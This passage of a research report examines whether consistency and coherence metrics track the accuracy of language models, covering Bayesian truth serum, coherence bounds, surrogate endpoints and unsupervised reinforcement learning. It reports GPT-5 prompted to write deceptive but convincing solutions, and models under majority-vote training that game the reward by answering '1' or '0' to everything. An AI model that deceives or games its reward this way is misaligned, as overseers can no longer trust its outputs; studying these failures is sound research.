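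Averaging scores by subject gives a higher correlation with accuracy, 0.50 overall. The correlation was 0.82 for biology, 0.80 for mathematics and 0.75 for physics, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Each data point is for one model on one subject, and the three models have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so differences in their general ability probably account for part of the positive correlations.

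Deceptive participants can also outscore honest ones when there are enough of them. With Mistral-7B as the expert and four participants, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three scored better. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest participants still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The paper recommends testing possible experts on a few labelled tasks and choosing the best, which is sensible as long as that expert is also the best choice for the unlabelled questions.

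### The Bayesian truth serum

In the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, voters answer a question and predict how others will answer it. The method rewards predictions that are accurate and answers that are more common than the group predicted.

For example, suppose 60% of voters say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and 40% say it isn't, but voters predict on average that 75% will say it is. A related rule called "surprisingly popular" chooses the answer that is more common than predicted, which here is the correct minority answer, "no". People who know that the capital is Canberra can often guess that others will say Sydney, while people who believe it is Sydney expect nearly everyone to agree.

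The truth serum rewards honest answers if voters treat their own opinions as evidence about other people's. Each voter then expects her opinion to be more common than the group predicts on average, so reporting it honestly gives her the best chance of a surprisingly common answer. This argument assumes that voters share a prior and that their opinions are independent given the truth.

In the ICML 2026 paper *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested Bayesian truth serum with four language models judging 871 code review items. Every variant of the truth serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote. A smaller test on 150 questions from three standard benchmarks showed the same pattern.

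The differences were statistically significant but apparently involved few items. The variants' p-values, from 0.0039 to 0.031, match what an exact test would give if the serum and the vote differed in correctness on only six to nine items and the serum was wrong on all of them.

However, every variant was better calibrated than the majority vote, with an expected calibration error 21% to 32% lower. Liu attributes both results to shrinkage, which reduces overconfidence but lowers accuracy somewhat, and recommends choosing the answer by majority vote and using the serum to estimate confidence.

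Liu blames the lower accuracy on shared pretraining, which breaks the assumption that opinions are independent. Language models also don't respond to the reward as strategic voters would, and their stated confidences are sampled text, not coherent probabilities. Bayesian truth serum needs voters who know something the majority doesn't, and such voters may be rare among models trained on much the same text.

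### The theoretical case for coherence

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues offer a reason to expect coherent answers to be accurate. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the whole set. This differs from the usual meaning of coherence in epistemology, which is mutual support.

In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest put mustard or something else on burgers, and ketchup or something else on fries, with 17.5% choosing each of the four combinations. Mayonnaise is the least popular choice for either food, at 30% against 35% for each alternative. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, with a coherence of log₂ 0.3 = −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Choosing the most probable answer to each question separately would therefore miss the most coherent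 set.

Mutual predictability is also higher for mayonnaise (0 compared with −2), but it does not depend on how common the pair of answers is. If only 1% of people chose mayonnaise for both and nobody chose it for just one, each choice would still predict the other perfectly, so mutual predictability would remain 0 while coherence would fall to −6.64. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues expect the two measures to favour similar answers when there are many questions, because each answer adds little to what the others already reveal.

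Coherent answers are easier to compress, since an answer that follows from the others takes little extra information to describe. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues prove that this limits how far a set's overall accuracy can differ from its accuracy on N randomly chosen questions with labels. With probability 1 − δ, the difference is at most

√((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N),

where χ is the set's coherence. For a hundred answers that each have a probability of 0.7 given the earlier ones, χ is −51.5. With 1,000 labelled samples and δ = 0.05, accuracy on the whole set is within 23 percentage points of accuracy on the samples. Without labels, the formula gives no limit at all. They argue that the pretrained model replaces some of this supervision, because it has already learned from a huge amount of text.

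They also prove that measuring coherence with the model closest to the process that generates the right answers maximises a lower bound on accuracy. They caution that this result concerns the worst case, and that they haven't compared coherence with other ways of favouring simple answers.

They answer the old objection that false beliefs can also be coherent by arguing that conspiracy theories contradict most of the text a model has learned from, so they start with a low probability. But this low starting probability counts only once against a set of answers, however many questions the set covers. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to a text coming from an ordinary author and 0.01 to it coming from an ideologue. The ordinary author answers each yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, independently, and the ideologue always gives the same false answers. For fifty questions,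 the set of true answers has a probability of 0.99 × 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, which is about half the ideologue's 0.01.

The most coherent set of answers is then entirely false. The example still meets the condition set by Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, that the truth be more coherent than an average set of answers from the model. If the ordinary author were right 99% of the time, the true set would be the most coherent by a wide margin, with a probability of 0.60. Coherence therefore works best where the model's knowledge is already reliable.

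They observed a milder version of such a takeover in an experiment on style. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve scientific and four emotional questions, then repeatedly rewrote each answer after reading the others. After 2,048 rounds, it answered the scientific questions in the style of the emotional ones. It described photosynthesis, for example, as an invitation to explore the "infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". They acknowledge that they chose the set-up that showed the effect most clearly.

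Their main test of coherence as a sign of truth used a judge with 0.6 billion parameters, far too weak to follow the mathematics. GPT-5 wrote solutions to groups of about five related problems, either honestly or under instructions to be wrong but convincing. The judge assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it read each solution separately. But when the researchers measured how much the solutions in a group helped predict one another, the honest ones scored higher.

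This is encouraging because the judge didn't need to understand the solutions. But the test compared honest answers with deliberately deceptive ones, so it doesn't show that the metric can detect GPT-5's honest mistakes. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues say it is also unclear whether the metric would detect unprompted deception.

### Features more salient than truth

Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when answers can be consistent with one another for reasons other than being true. They used several unsupervised methods, including CCS, and methods trained only on easy labelled questions. They replaced ICM with a method that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels, because previous work had found that the two methods produced similarly accurate labels. ICM itself might have done somewhat better or worse.

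In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem. The researchers added an irrelevant feature to one of the two, chosen at random:

| Added feature | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor endorses one solution's answer | Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points |
| One solution has extra or altered punctuation | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
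| One solution is in the past or future tense | Most methods stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion was the most salient feature to the model. This is plausible, but they infer salience from the results, so researchers can't use it to predict which features will cause problems.

Telling the model which feature to look for often didn't help. LIAR is a collection of political statements labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked which statements were left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When it asked which were factually correct, all but one kind of method still matched the political labels better. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched the labels for toxicity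 at least as well as those for sexual explicitness.

Mutual predictability would reward this mistake. Suppose the judge gives each hidden label a probability of 0.95 when the labels follow political leaning, and 0.7 when they follow the facts. Over a hundred statements, the political labels would have a total log probability (base 2) of −7.4, and the factual labels −51.5. Because the political labels score higher, a better search would find them more reliably.

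The methods also gave confident scores to claims that have no right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions and measured how much of the variation in the scores came from the maths. A method that gave confident scores to maths and neutral scores to opinions would get close to 100%, and one that scored both alike would get 50%. No method that lacked correct labels for the task reached 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths.

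Unlabelled data may also contain too few examples of what the researcher wants to find. In another test, the methods had to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but 0.67 with the 8B model.

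Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes, and adding easy labelled questions to the unsupervised training. Both sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably. On LIAR, only combinations of probes gave answers that matched the facts better than the politics. This suggests that the model's activations contained some information about truth that the individual probes missed.

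## Using a validated metric where there are no labels

A researcher who has validated a metric on last year's elections might apply it to questions about the fusion plant or the ethics of eating meat. She would then be assuming that the metric still tracks accuracy on those questions, and whether she can test that assumption depends on why the labels are missing.

### Delayed, costly and contested labels

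Some forecasting questions, such as whether a fusion plant will run before 2040, have no label yet but will eventually get one. Researchers can record the forecasts and consistency scores now and compare them with the outcomes later. Until then, they can validate the metric only on questions that resolve sooner.

Other labels take a long time to get. A mathematician might need two days to check a long proof, and a laboratory might need a month to repeat an experiment. Researchers can't label ten thousand such answers, but they can usually label a few dozen. This is the easiest case, because they can test the metric on some of the questions they care about.

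On contested questions, more time or money won't produce a label that everyone accepts. Researchers could ask a panel of philosophers whether eating meat is wrong, but matching the panel's verdicts would only show that a metric predicts what the panel thinks. They could instead check the factual claims in a model's argument, such as how much land cattle farming uses, or look for faults that both sides would recognise, such as ignoring an obvious objection. He and colleagues suggest validating the Martingale Score in open-ended domains against other consequences of entrenchment. These tests can support claims about the quality of the reasoning, but not about whether the conclusion is true.

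The same data can provide a label for one question but not another. For example, a conference's decision to accept a paper is the right answer to "Will the committee accept this paper?" but is only one committee's opinion on "Is this good research?"

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a well-developed theory of a similar problem. Counting deaths in a trial can take years, so investigators often measure something they can observe sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They call this measure a surrogate endpoint and the outcome that matters to patients the true endpoint.

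The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known example of a surrogate that failed. People with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those heartbeats, so doctors prescribed them to prevent deaths. CAST took patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed and randomly assigned them to stay on a drug or switch to a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

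In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate has to do for a test of the treatment's effect on it to be a valid test of the effect on the true endpoint. Others usually summarise his conditions as four criteria, which also apply to a consistency metric:

| Criterion | Heart drugs | Consistency metric |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment changes the surrogate | The drug suppresses irregular heartbeats | A new prompt changes the self-consistency score C |
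| The treatment changes the true endpoint | The drug changes the death rate | The prompt changes accuracy |
| The surrogate predicts the true endpoint | Patients with more irregular heartbeats die more often | Answers with a higher C are right more often |
| The surrogate captures the whole effect | Patients with the same heart rhythm are equally likely to die with or without the drug | Answers with the same C are equally likely to be right under either prompt |

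The heart drugs failed the fourth criterion, probably because they could themselves trigger fatal rhythms. A correlation between consistency and accuracy is evidence only for the third criterion.

Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. Suppose a new prompt tells a model to prefer the standard textbook answer:

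| | Share of answers that are consistent | Consistent answers that are right | Inconsistent answers that are right | All answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| New prompt | 90% | 60% | 20% | 56% |

Consistent answers are more accurate than inconsistent ones under both prompts. The new prompt makes far more answers consistent, but overall accuracy falls. It has made the model repeat textbook errors that it used to make only some of the time.

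In Ding's audit of self-consistency, GPT-4.1 mini became slightly less consistent on GPQA but more accurate when told to reason step by step. Chance could explain some of the difference, but a researcher who chose the prompt by consistency would have chosen the less accurate one.

Prentice's criteria apply to one treatment in one group of patients. To find out whether a surrogate works more widely, statisticians such as Marc Buyse and Geert Molenberghs compare many trials. They plot each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the true endpoint on the other. If the points lie close to a line, the effect on the surrogate in a new trial predicts the effect on the true endpoint. The line also shows how large an improvement in the surrogate must be to predict any benefit to patients.

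For consistency metrics, each data point would be the effect of one change to a system on both consistency and accuracy in one domain, such as the effect of a new prompt on answers to legal questions. Most of the studies in this report instead correlate levels of consistency and accuracy across answers or models.

Even a surrogate with good results across trials is valid only for certain uses. The United States drug regulator's table of accepted surrogates lists each one with a disease, a patient population and a type of drug. A claim about a consistency metric should likewise specify the metric, the kind of system and the domain, as in "The conditional check tracks accuracy for 2024 language models on forecasts a few months ahead." Changing any of the three requires new evidence.

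### Agreement between classifiers in a new domain

Researchers often have labels for one set of images but not for a different set, such as photographs taken in fog. They call this difference between the sets distribution shift. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that agreement between image classifiers can often be used to predict how accurate each one will be on the unlabeled images.

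Their method uses an earlier discovery. If we plot many classifiers on a graph, with accuracy on the old images on one axis and accuracy on the new images on the other, the points often lie almost exactly on a line. We can't draw this line without labels for the new images. But we can draw a second graph of how often each pair of classifiers agrees on the old images and on the new ones. Baek and colleagues found that when the accuracies lie on a line, the agreements between neural networks lie on almost the same line. Researchers can therefore estimate the slope a and intercept b from agreement and use them to predict accuracy:

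Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new images) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on old images) + b.

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, which makes the points fit a straight line better. For foggy photographs, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. If a classifier has 90% accuracy on clear photographs, Φ⁻¹ converts that to 1.28. The formula then gives 0.870 × 1.28 − 0.239 = 0.88, which converts back to 81% accuracy in fog. The line Baek and colleagues fitted with labels gives 80%.

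They tested hundreds of networks on more than twenty shifts. These are some of the results for a refined version of the method:

| New images | Fit of the agreement line (R²) | Average error of the accuracy estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images from other places and times | 0.995 | 1.3 points |
| Photographs in fog | 0.996 | 1.5 points |
| A re-creation of a standard photograph dataset | 0.996 | 3.9 points |
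| Wildlife camera images | 0.424 | 5.0 points |
| Cancer tissue images | 0.226 | 5.5 points |

Researchers can see without labels when the agreements don't lie on a line, as with the wildlife and tissue images, and take that as a sign that the method may fail. But this check doesn't catch every failure. On the re-created dataset, the agreements fitted a line almost perfectly, but its slope differed from that of the accuracy line, and the estimates were off by nearly four points.

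The match between the two lines is an observed pattern, and it did not hold for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) derives conditions under which the match occurs, but for a simplified model of learning. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that mislabelled training data and irrelevant features can make the classifiers that do best on the labelled images do worst on the new ones.

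*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes a failure that matters more for language models. The original method used networks trained separately from scratch. The later study started from one large pretrained model, such as GPT-2 or the image model CLIP, and briefly trained several copies on a task. When the copies differed only in the order of their training examples or in which examples they saw, they continued to agree on new data even as their accuracy fell. Agreement reliably matched accuracy only when each copy started with a different random final layer. For CLIP on corrupted photographs, the accuracy estimates from those copies were off by an average of 15% of the true value, compared with 36% or 37% for the other copies.

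Repeated samples from one language model all come from the same weights, so we should expect them to have this problem too. In the same study, agreement did track accuracy on language tasks for groups of models with different pretraining data, which is a reason to compare different models instead.

Training on labels in one domain doesn't guarantee success in another either. *Circe* (2026) tested two classifiers trained on labelled examples to detect errors from a language model's internal activations. On four benchmarks of general knowledge and mathematics, their AUROCs were between 0.46 and 0.58, close to guessing. Three label-free methods that also use internal activations transferred better, with AUROCs above 0.55 on every benchmark, though 0.55 is also close to guessing.

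### Why unlabelled data are not enough

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can estimate accuracy in every new domain from unlabelled data. Even with complete knowledge of the labelled domain and unlimited unlabelled questions from the new one, we would still need an assumption about how questions relate to answers in the new domain.

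Suppose a model predicts that a building project will finish on time if it has full funding and late otherwise. In the labelled data, 500 of 1,000 projects finished on time, and 450 of those had full funding. Of the 500 late projects, 150 had full funding. The model is therefore wrong about 50 + 150 = 200 projects, or 20%.

The new domain also has 1,000 projects, 780 of them with full funding, and nobody knows which will finish on time. There are at least two ways to explain the increase in funding:

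- **Funding has become easier to get.** A funded project is still late 25% of the time, and an unfunded one still finishes on time 12.5% of the time. The model is wrong about 0.25 × 780 + 0.125 × 220 ≈ 223 projects, or 22%.
- **More projects succeed.** If 800 projects will finish on time, and funding is as common as before among projects that finish on time (90%) and late ones (30%), we would also see 720 + 60 = 780 funded projects. The model is wrong about 80 + 60 = 140 projects, or 14%.

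The unlabelled data and the model's answers are identical in both cases, so any consistency metric computed from those answers has the same value. Unless we assume that something has stayed the same, the error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

However, an estimate proposed by Garg and colleagues works well in many domains. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled examples below it equals the model's error rate on those examples. Their estimate of the error rate on new examples is the share that falls below the same threshold. Researchers could do the same with C. If a model is wrong on 20% of labelled questions and 20% of its answers to them have a C below 0.7, they would estimate an error rate of 35% in a domain where 35% of answers have a C below 0.7. Baek and colleagues tested the confidence version. Its estimates were within about two points on most of the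 shifts where accuracies lay on a line, but about twelve points off on the wildlife and tissue images.

In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) found that earlier methods of this kind were accurate on average, but when they were wrong, they usually erred in the dangerous direction by overestimating accuracy. The overestimate grew as true accuracy fell. We would expect this if a model makes new errors confidently and consistently in an unfamiliar domain. They point out that anyone who uses these methods implicitly assumes that whatever made them work in past tests will hold in the next domain.

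They propose a more cautious method that makes the assumption explicit. It trains a second, simple classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on the labelled images and disagree with it as much as possible on the new ones. Suppose the first classifier is wrong on 10% of the labelled images, and the critic disagrees with it on 5% of the labelled images and 35% of the new ones. The method adds the 30-point difference to the known error rate, so the error rate on the new images should be at most 40%, plus about four points to allow for chance if there are 5,000 images of each kind. This bound holds if the true error rate rises no more than disagreement with the critic does, which was the case in nearly all their image tests. The method can't help with a moral question where people dispute the true labels.

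### Two extrapolations from forecasting

He et al. extrapolate from forecasting to moral and political opinion. In forecasting, Martingale Scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions. Scores were higher on r/ChangeMyView than on forecasting questions in 35 of the 36 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning method. They conclude that the scores on r/ChangeMyView suggest "consistently worsened judgment" there too.

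The forecasting result compares set-ups that answered the same kind of question, but the conclusion compares two kinds. The conclusion follows only if a given score indicates equally bad reasoning in both domains, which is a version of Prentice's fourth criterion. A high score on moral questions might instead mean that a model's first impressions are underconfident, or that the judge model rates moral arguments differently from forecasting arguments.

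Paper review offers a partial test because it relies on judgment, as moral argument does, but has labels. Its scores were closer to those on r/ChangeMyView than to those in forecasting, but the study didn't demonstrate a link between scores and accuracy in paper review, possibly because acceptance decisions are noisy. The only test outside forecasting therefore didn't support extrapolating that link to r/ChangeMyView, which has no labels. The high scores on r/ChangeMyView are a reason to look at the reasoning more closely, but they aren't evidence that the conclusions are worse.

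The second case concerns accuracy itself. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* compares system prompts by how accurately models forecast events and predict the outcomes of paper reviews, averaging each prompt's results over about ten models. The correlation between the two accuracies was zero, so a prompt that improved forecasting was no more likely than any other to improve predictions of review outcomes.

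This limits how well a metric from one domain can predict accuracy in the other. Suppose we score each prompt by the consistency of its forecasts, and these scores correlate with forecasting accuracy at r. If forecasting accuracy and paper-review accuracy are truly uncorrelated, the scores' correlation with paper-review accuracy can't be more than √(1 − r²), which is 0.44 when r is 0.9. The better the scores track forecasting accuracy, the less they can help us choose a prompt for paper review. This limit doesn't apply if we measure consistency again on the paper-review questions, but then we need evidence that the metric works there.

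The true correlation may not be exactly zero. In a similar comparison in the essay, the prompts' average Brier scores in forecasting ranged only from 0.215 to 0.235, so noise could hide a weak relationship. Averaging over models also hides the effect of any prompt that helps some models in both domains and harms others. The result is about prompts, so more capable models could still be better at both tasks.

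### Leaving out whole domains

Researchers can test how well a metric transfers to a new domain by treating one labelled domain as if it had no labels. They choose the metric, the cutoff and any calibration using the other domains, then check the result against the labels they set aside, and repeat this for each domain. Randomly splitting the questions doesn't test transfer to a new domain, because every domain then appears on both sides of the split.

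A metric's results can differ widely between tasks. In the finance study by Zhang and colleagues, 56% of the models' errors on the three multiple-choice exams together passed the filter, which required a consistency of at least 0.8. Using that figure to predict the share for FinQA's calculations would have given a large underestimate, because 83% of the errors there passed. The direction of a correlation can also change, as it did for the negation check when Paleka and colleagues moved from forecasting sites to news questions.

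Some studies leave out models instead. *Operadic consistency* (2026) fits a line that predicts a model's accuracy from the consistency of its answers to multi-step questions. When fitted to eleven models, the line predicts the accuracy of a twelfth with an average error of 3 percentage points. This is useful for evaluating a new model on a dataset that already has labels. But the line for each dataset comes from labelled results on that same dataset, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on a dataset without labels.

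Results should be reported separately for each domain. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models as judges, reports that several judges seemed reasonably well calibrated when the domains were pooled, but that pooling can hide large errors in individual domains that cancel out.

The number of domains, not the number of questions, limits what this method can show. If a researcher leaves out each of five domains in turn and the metric works in all five, it could still fail in up to 45% of similar domains, at the 95% confidence level (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). This bound assumes that the target domain is drawn at random from the same collection as the five, which isn't true of moral questions if the collection consists of exams and forecasts.

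### Labelling a small random sample

When labels are expensive but obtainable, a small sample from the target domain is better evidence than any number of labels from other domains. Zhang and colleagues recommend using such a sample to estimate how many errors pass a consistency filter before trusting the filter in a new domain. The sample has to be random, because if experts label the easiest answers first, the model will look more accurate than it is.

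A method called prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small labelled sample with a score for every answer. It averages the score over all the unlabelled answers, then corrects the result by the average error of the score on the labelled ones:

estimated accuracy = average score of unlabelled answers + average of (label − score) in the labelled sample.

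Suppose a model has answered 10,000 questions, and its answers average 0.80 on a consistency score that researchers calibrated in another domain. Experts check 200 more answers, chosen at random from the same domain as the 10,000, and label each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. They find that 132 are right, so the average label is 0.66. The average score of those 200 answers is 0.79. The estimated accuracy on the 10,000 questions is 0.80 + (0.66 − 0.79) = 0.67. The score alone would have overestimated accuracy by about 13 percentage points.

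The margin of error depends on how well the score tracks correctness in the target domain. With n labelled and N unlabelled answers, the variance of the estimate is

Var(label − score)/n + Var(score)/N.

If the score has a standard deviation of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.5 with correctness, the 95% interval is 67% plus or minus 5.7 points. With the 200 labels alone, it would be 66% plus or minus 6.6 points, so using the score narrows the interval about as much as adding 65 labels would.

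If the score is unrelated to correctness, the estimate is still right on average, but its margin of error grows to 7.4 points. A later version of the method avoids most of this increase by giving a poor score less weight. With the best weight and many unlabelled answers, n labels combined with a score that has a correlation of r with correctness give about the same precision as n/(1 − r²) labels alone.

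Under this formula, a calibrated score whose correlation with correctness was between 0.20 and 0.38, the range for C on GPQA in Ding's audit, would make 200 labels as informative as 208 to 234 labels alone. The highest correlation on AIME, 0.59, would make them as informative as about 307. Consistency is a helpful supplement in these cases, but most of the information about average accuracy still comes from the labels.

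A small labelled sample gives only a rough estimate of a filter's error rate. If about 90% of 200 labelled answers pass and ten of the passing answers are wrong, the error rate among them is 5.6%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 10%. On contested questions, the same calculation only estimates how often the model agrees with whoever supplied the labels.

### Waiting for delayed labels

Researchers can prepare a test of forecasts now and finish it when the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions about events before or during 2028 and combined them into 300 checks for each of their ten rules. The questions include whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three consecutive years before January 2028, and whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union by then.

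They ran one forecaster on the set, a version of GPT-4o that reasons step by step. By the arbitrage metric, it failed 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional checks, but only 7% of the checks on whether an event is rated at least as probable as another event that implies it. They call the results the best available proxy for comparing long-term forecasting ability, and add that "many caveats apply".

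When the outcomes are known, researchers will be able to test whether this forecaster was less accurate on the questions where it was inconsistent, but testing whether more consistent forecasters were more accurate requires forecasts from many models. Those forecasts need to be recorded before the events, because companies withdraw old models and newer ones may learn the outcomes in training. Anyone who wants to use the 2028 questions to validate a metric across models should save the answers of as many models as possible now.

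Scoring the set early can also bias the results. A question about whether something will happen before January 2028 can resolve as "yes" as soon as it happens, but usually can't resolve as "no" until the deadline. The questions that resolve first will therefore include too many "yes" answers, and a forecaster that gives high probabilities to everything will look better than it should. Researchers can avoid this bias by waiting until every question with the same deadline has closed.

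The 2028 results will come more than a decade before the fusion plant's 2040 deadline. To help judge whether the metric works that far ahead, researchers can measure the correlation at several horizons, such as three months, one year and three years. If it stays about the same, they have some reason to use the metric on longer forecasts. If it falls steadily as the horizon lengthens, they should expect it to be weaker still for 2040.

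## Training and selecting models on consistency

Using a consistency metric to choose between models or to train one can weaken the metric's link with accuracy. Training is riskier because it can produce kinds of models that weren't in the validation study.

Suppose a model's consistency score is the sum of its knowledge and its tendency to repeat stock answers, and that these two are unrelated among existing models, with standard deviations of 3 points and 1 point. The score then has a correlation of 0.95 with knowledge, and the highest scorer of twenty models will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations more knowledgeable than a typical one. But training can produce models unlike those twenty. If a change to the weights adds ten points of stock answering and removes one point of knowledge, the score rises by nine points, so training on the score favours the change even though it makes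 the model worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people use it as a target.

Selecting from many candidates can go wrong in the same way. A researcher who picks from ten thousand prompts, or from hundreds of versions of a model saved during training, is more likely to end up with one that scores well for the wrong reason.

### ArbitrageForecaster

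Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster to find out whether making a forecaster more consistent also makes it more accurate. It corrects the answers of an existing forecaster without retraining it:

1. It takes a question and generates others that complete a logical rule, such as the question's negation.
2. It asks the existing forecaster for a probability on each one.
3. It finds the prices to which a trader would move these forecasts to guarantee the largest profit. These new prices obey the rule.
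4. It returns the new price of the original question as its forecast.

The corrected forecasts can still conflict with one another. Suppose the existing forecaster gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording of it, and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. ArbitrageForecaster answers the original question by combining the first two forecasts, which gives about 0.55, and answers the first rewording by combining the last two, which gives about 0.65. The gap is as large as before. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the procedure to its own output, up to four times. This takes a lot of computation, because each extra layer doubles the number of forecasts needed with a two-question rule.

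They tested the procedure on GPT-4o mini with the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence rules. Each layer made the forecasts more consistent on whichever rule the procedure used, with the largest gain for negation. Using negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both. But neither consistency on other rules nor the Brier score reliably improved.

The procedure adds no information about the event, which is probably why accuracy didn't improve. The experiments were small, so they don't rule out some benefit from using many rules at once. Paleka and colleagues nevertheless take them as evidence that a model trained on consistency could learn to score well on consistency without forecasting better. They suggest training on a random selection of rules, or having an adversary write checks it expects the model to fail.

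### Rewarding the majority answer

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights to make outputs that earn a reward more likely. For maths problems, the reward usually comes from an answer key. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, replaced the key with the model's own majority vote:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. The software finds the most common final answer to each problem.
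3. Solutions that reach this answer earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
4. The software updates the weights, and the next round starts with the updated model.

If 20 of the 32 solutions agree, the average reward is 0.625. The update raises the probability of those 20, whose rewards are 0.375 above the average, and lowers the probability of the other 12, whose rewards are 0.625 below it. If all 32 agree, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

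Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for consistency on three sets of problems. At its best, the model was right about twice as often as before on competition problems it hadn't trained on. On two of the training sets, it roughly matched a model trained with the answer key. On the third, a set of 17,398 difficult problems called DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final performance of training with the key, peaked after 400 to 600 updates, and then got much worse. After 1,200 updates, it responded to every problem with incoherent text and the answer "1".

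A model that gives the same answer to every question earns the maximum reward for consistency, because its samples always agree. The reward jumped just as accuracy on the test problems collapsed, so choosing the saved version of the model with the highest reward would have meant choosing one from after the collapse.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 updates on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B still worked out the right answer to a question about a sugar solution, 68.4 grams, but then gave "0" as its final answer. It did the same with a question about a spinning wheel, and both responses earned the full reward.

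*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared majority voting with four rewards based on a model's confidence. Performance rose and then fell with all five. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short responses, since every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetitive responses. Majority voting was among the slowest to fail, but it still collapsed after about 1,000 updates with the most stable settings tested.

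### What separates success from collapse

Rewarding the majority answer mostly strengthens a preference the model already has. He, Zuo and colleagues show that if each round of training ran to completion, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor. With a factor of 3, an answer the model gives 60% of the time would rise to 82% after one round and 93% after two. Real updates stop short of completion, but if the majority answer never changes, the model eventually gives it every time.

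The result therefore depends on how many questions have a correct majority at the start, which we can't infer from average accuracy. For example, suppose one model has a 55% chance of being right on every yes-or-no question, while another has a 70% chance on half of them and a 40% chance on the rest. Both start with 55% accuracy, but if training strengthened every majority until it was unanimous, the first would reach 100% and the second would fall to 50%.

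This calculation treats each question separately, but changing the model's weights also affects its answers to other questions. He, Zuo and colleagues trained a model on six problems, one at a time, and the answers that earned the highest reward were mostly wrong. The model still learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. Evidently, training on wrong answers can improve reasoning in general, at least for a while.

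Several choices made the difference between a stable run and a collapse:

| What varied | Stable | Collapsed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training problems | 32 or 128 | 512 or more | He, Zuo and colleagues |
| Starting model | A Qwen model already trained to reason | A Qwen base model | He, Zuo and colleagues |
| Difficulty | The easiest third of DAPO | All of DAPO | Shafayat and colleagues |
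| Model that supplies the votes | The original model, kept fixed | The model in training | Shafayat and colleagues |

When the targets come from the original model's votes, the model in training can't change them. If it starts answering "1" to everything, it earns a reward only on problems where the original model's vote was "1". Shafayat and colleagues found that training on these fixed votes gave about the same accuracy as using fresh votes. They also identified easy problems without labels by choosing those on which the original model's samples agreed most, though they warn that longer training might still cause a collapse.

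It may seem odd that more training problems make things worse. Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a mathematical model in which each problem has its own parameter and all of them share one more, such as a general bias towards a certain answer. With N problems, each problem's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter gets a contribution from every problem. A larger N therefore gives a small shared bias more time to grow before the model has settled on separate answers. Collapse occurs above roughly

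N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F\*/F(a)])

problems. Here δ is the size of the initial random bias, λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer, and F(a) is how fast a problem's majority strengthens when the model starts with confidence a. F\* is the highest value that F can take.

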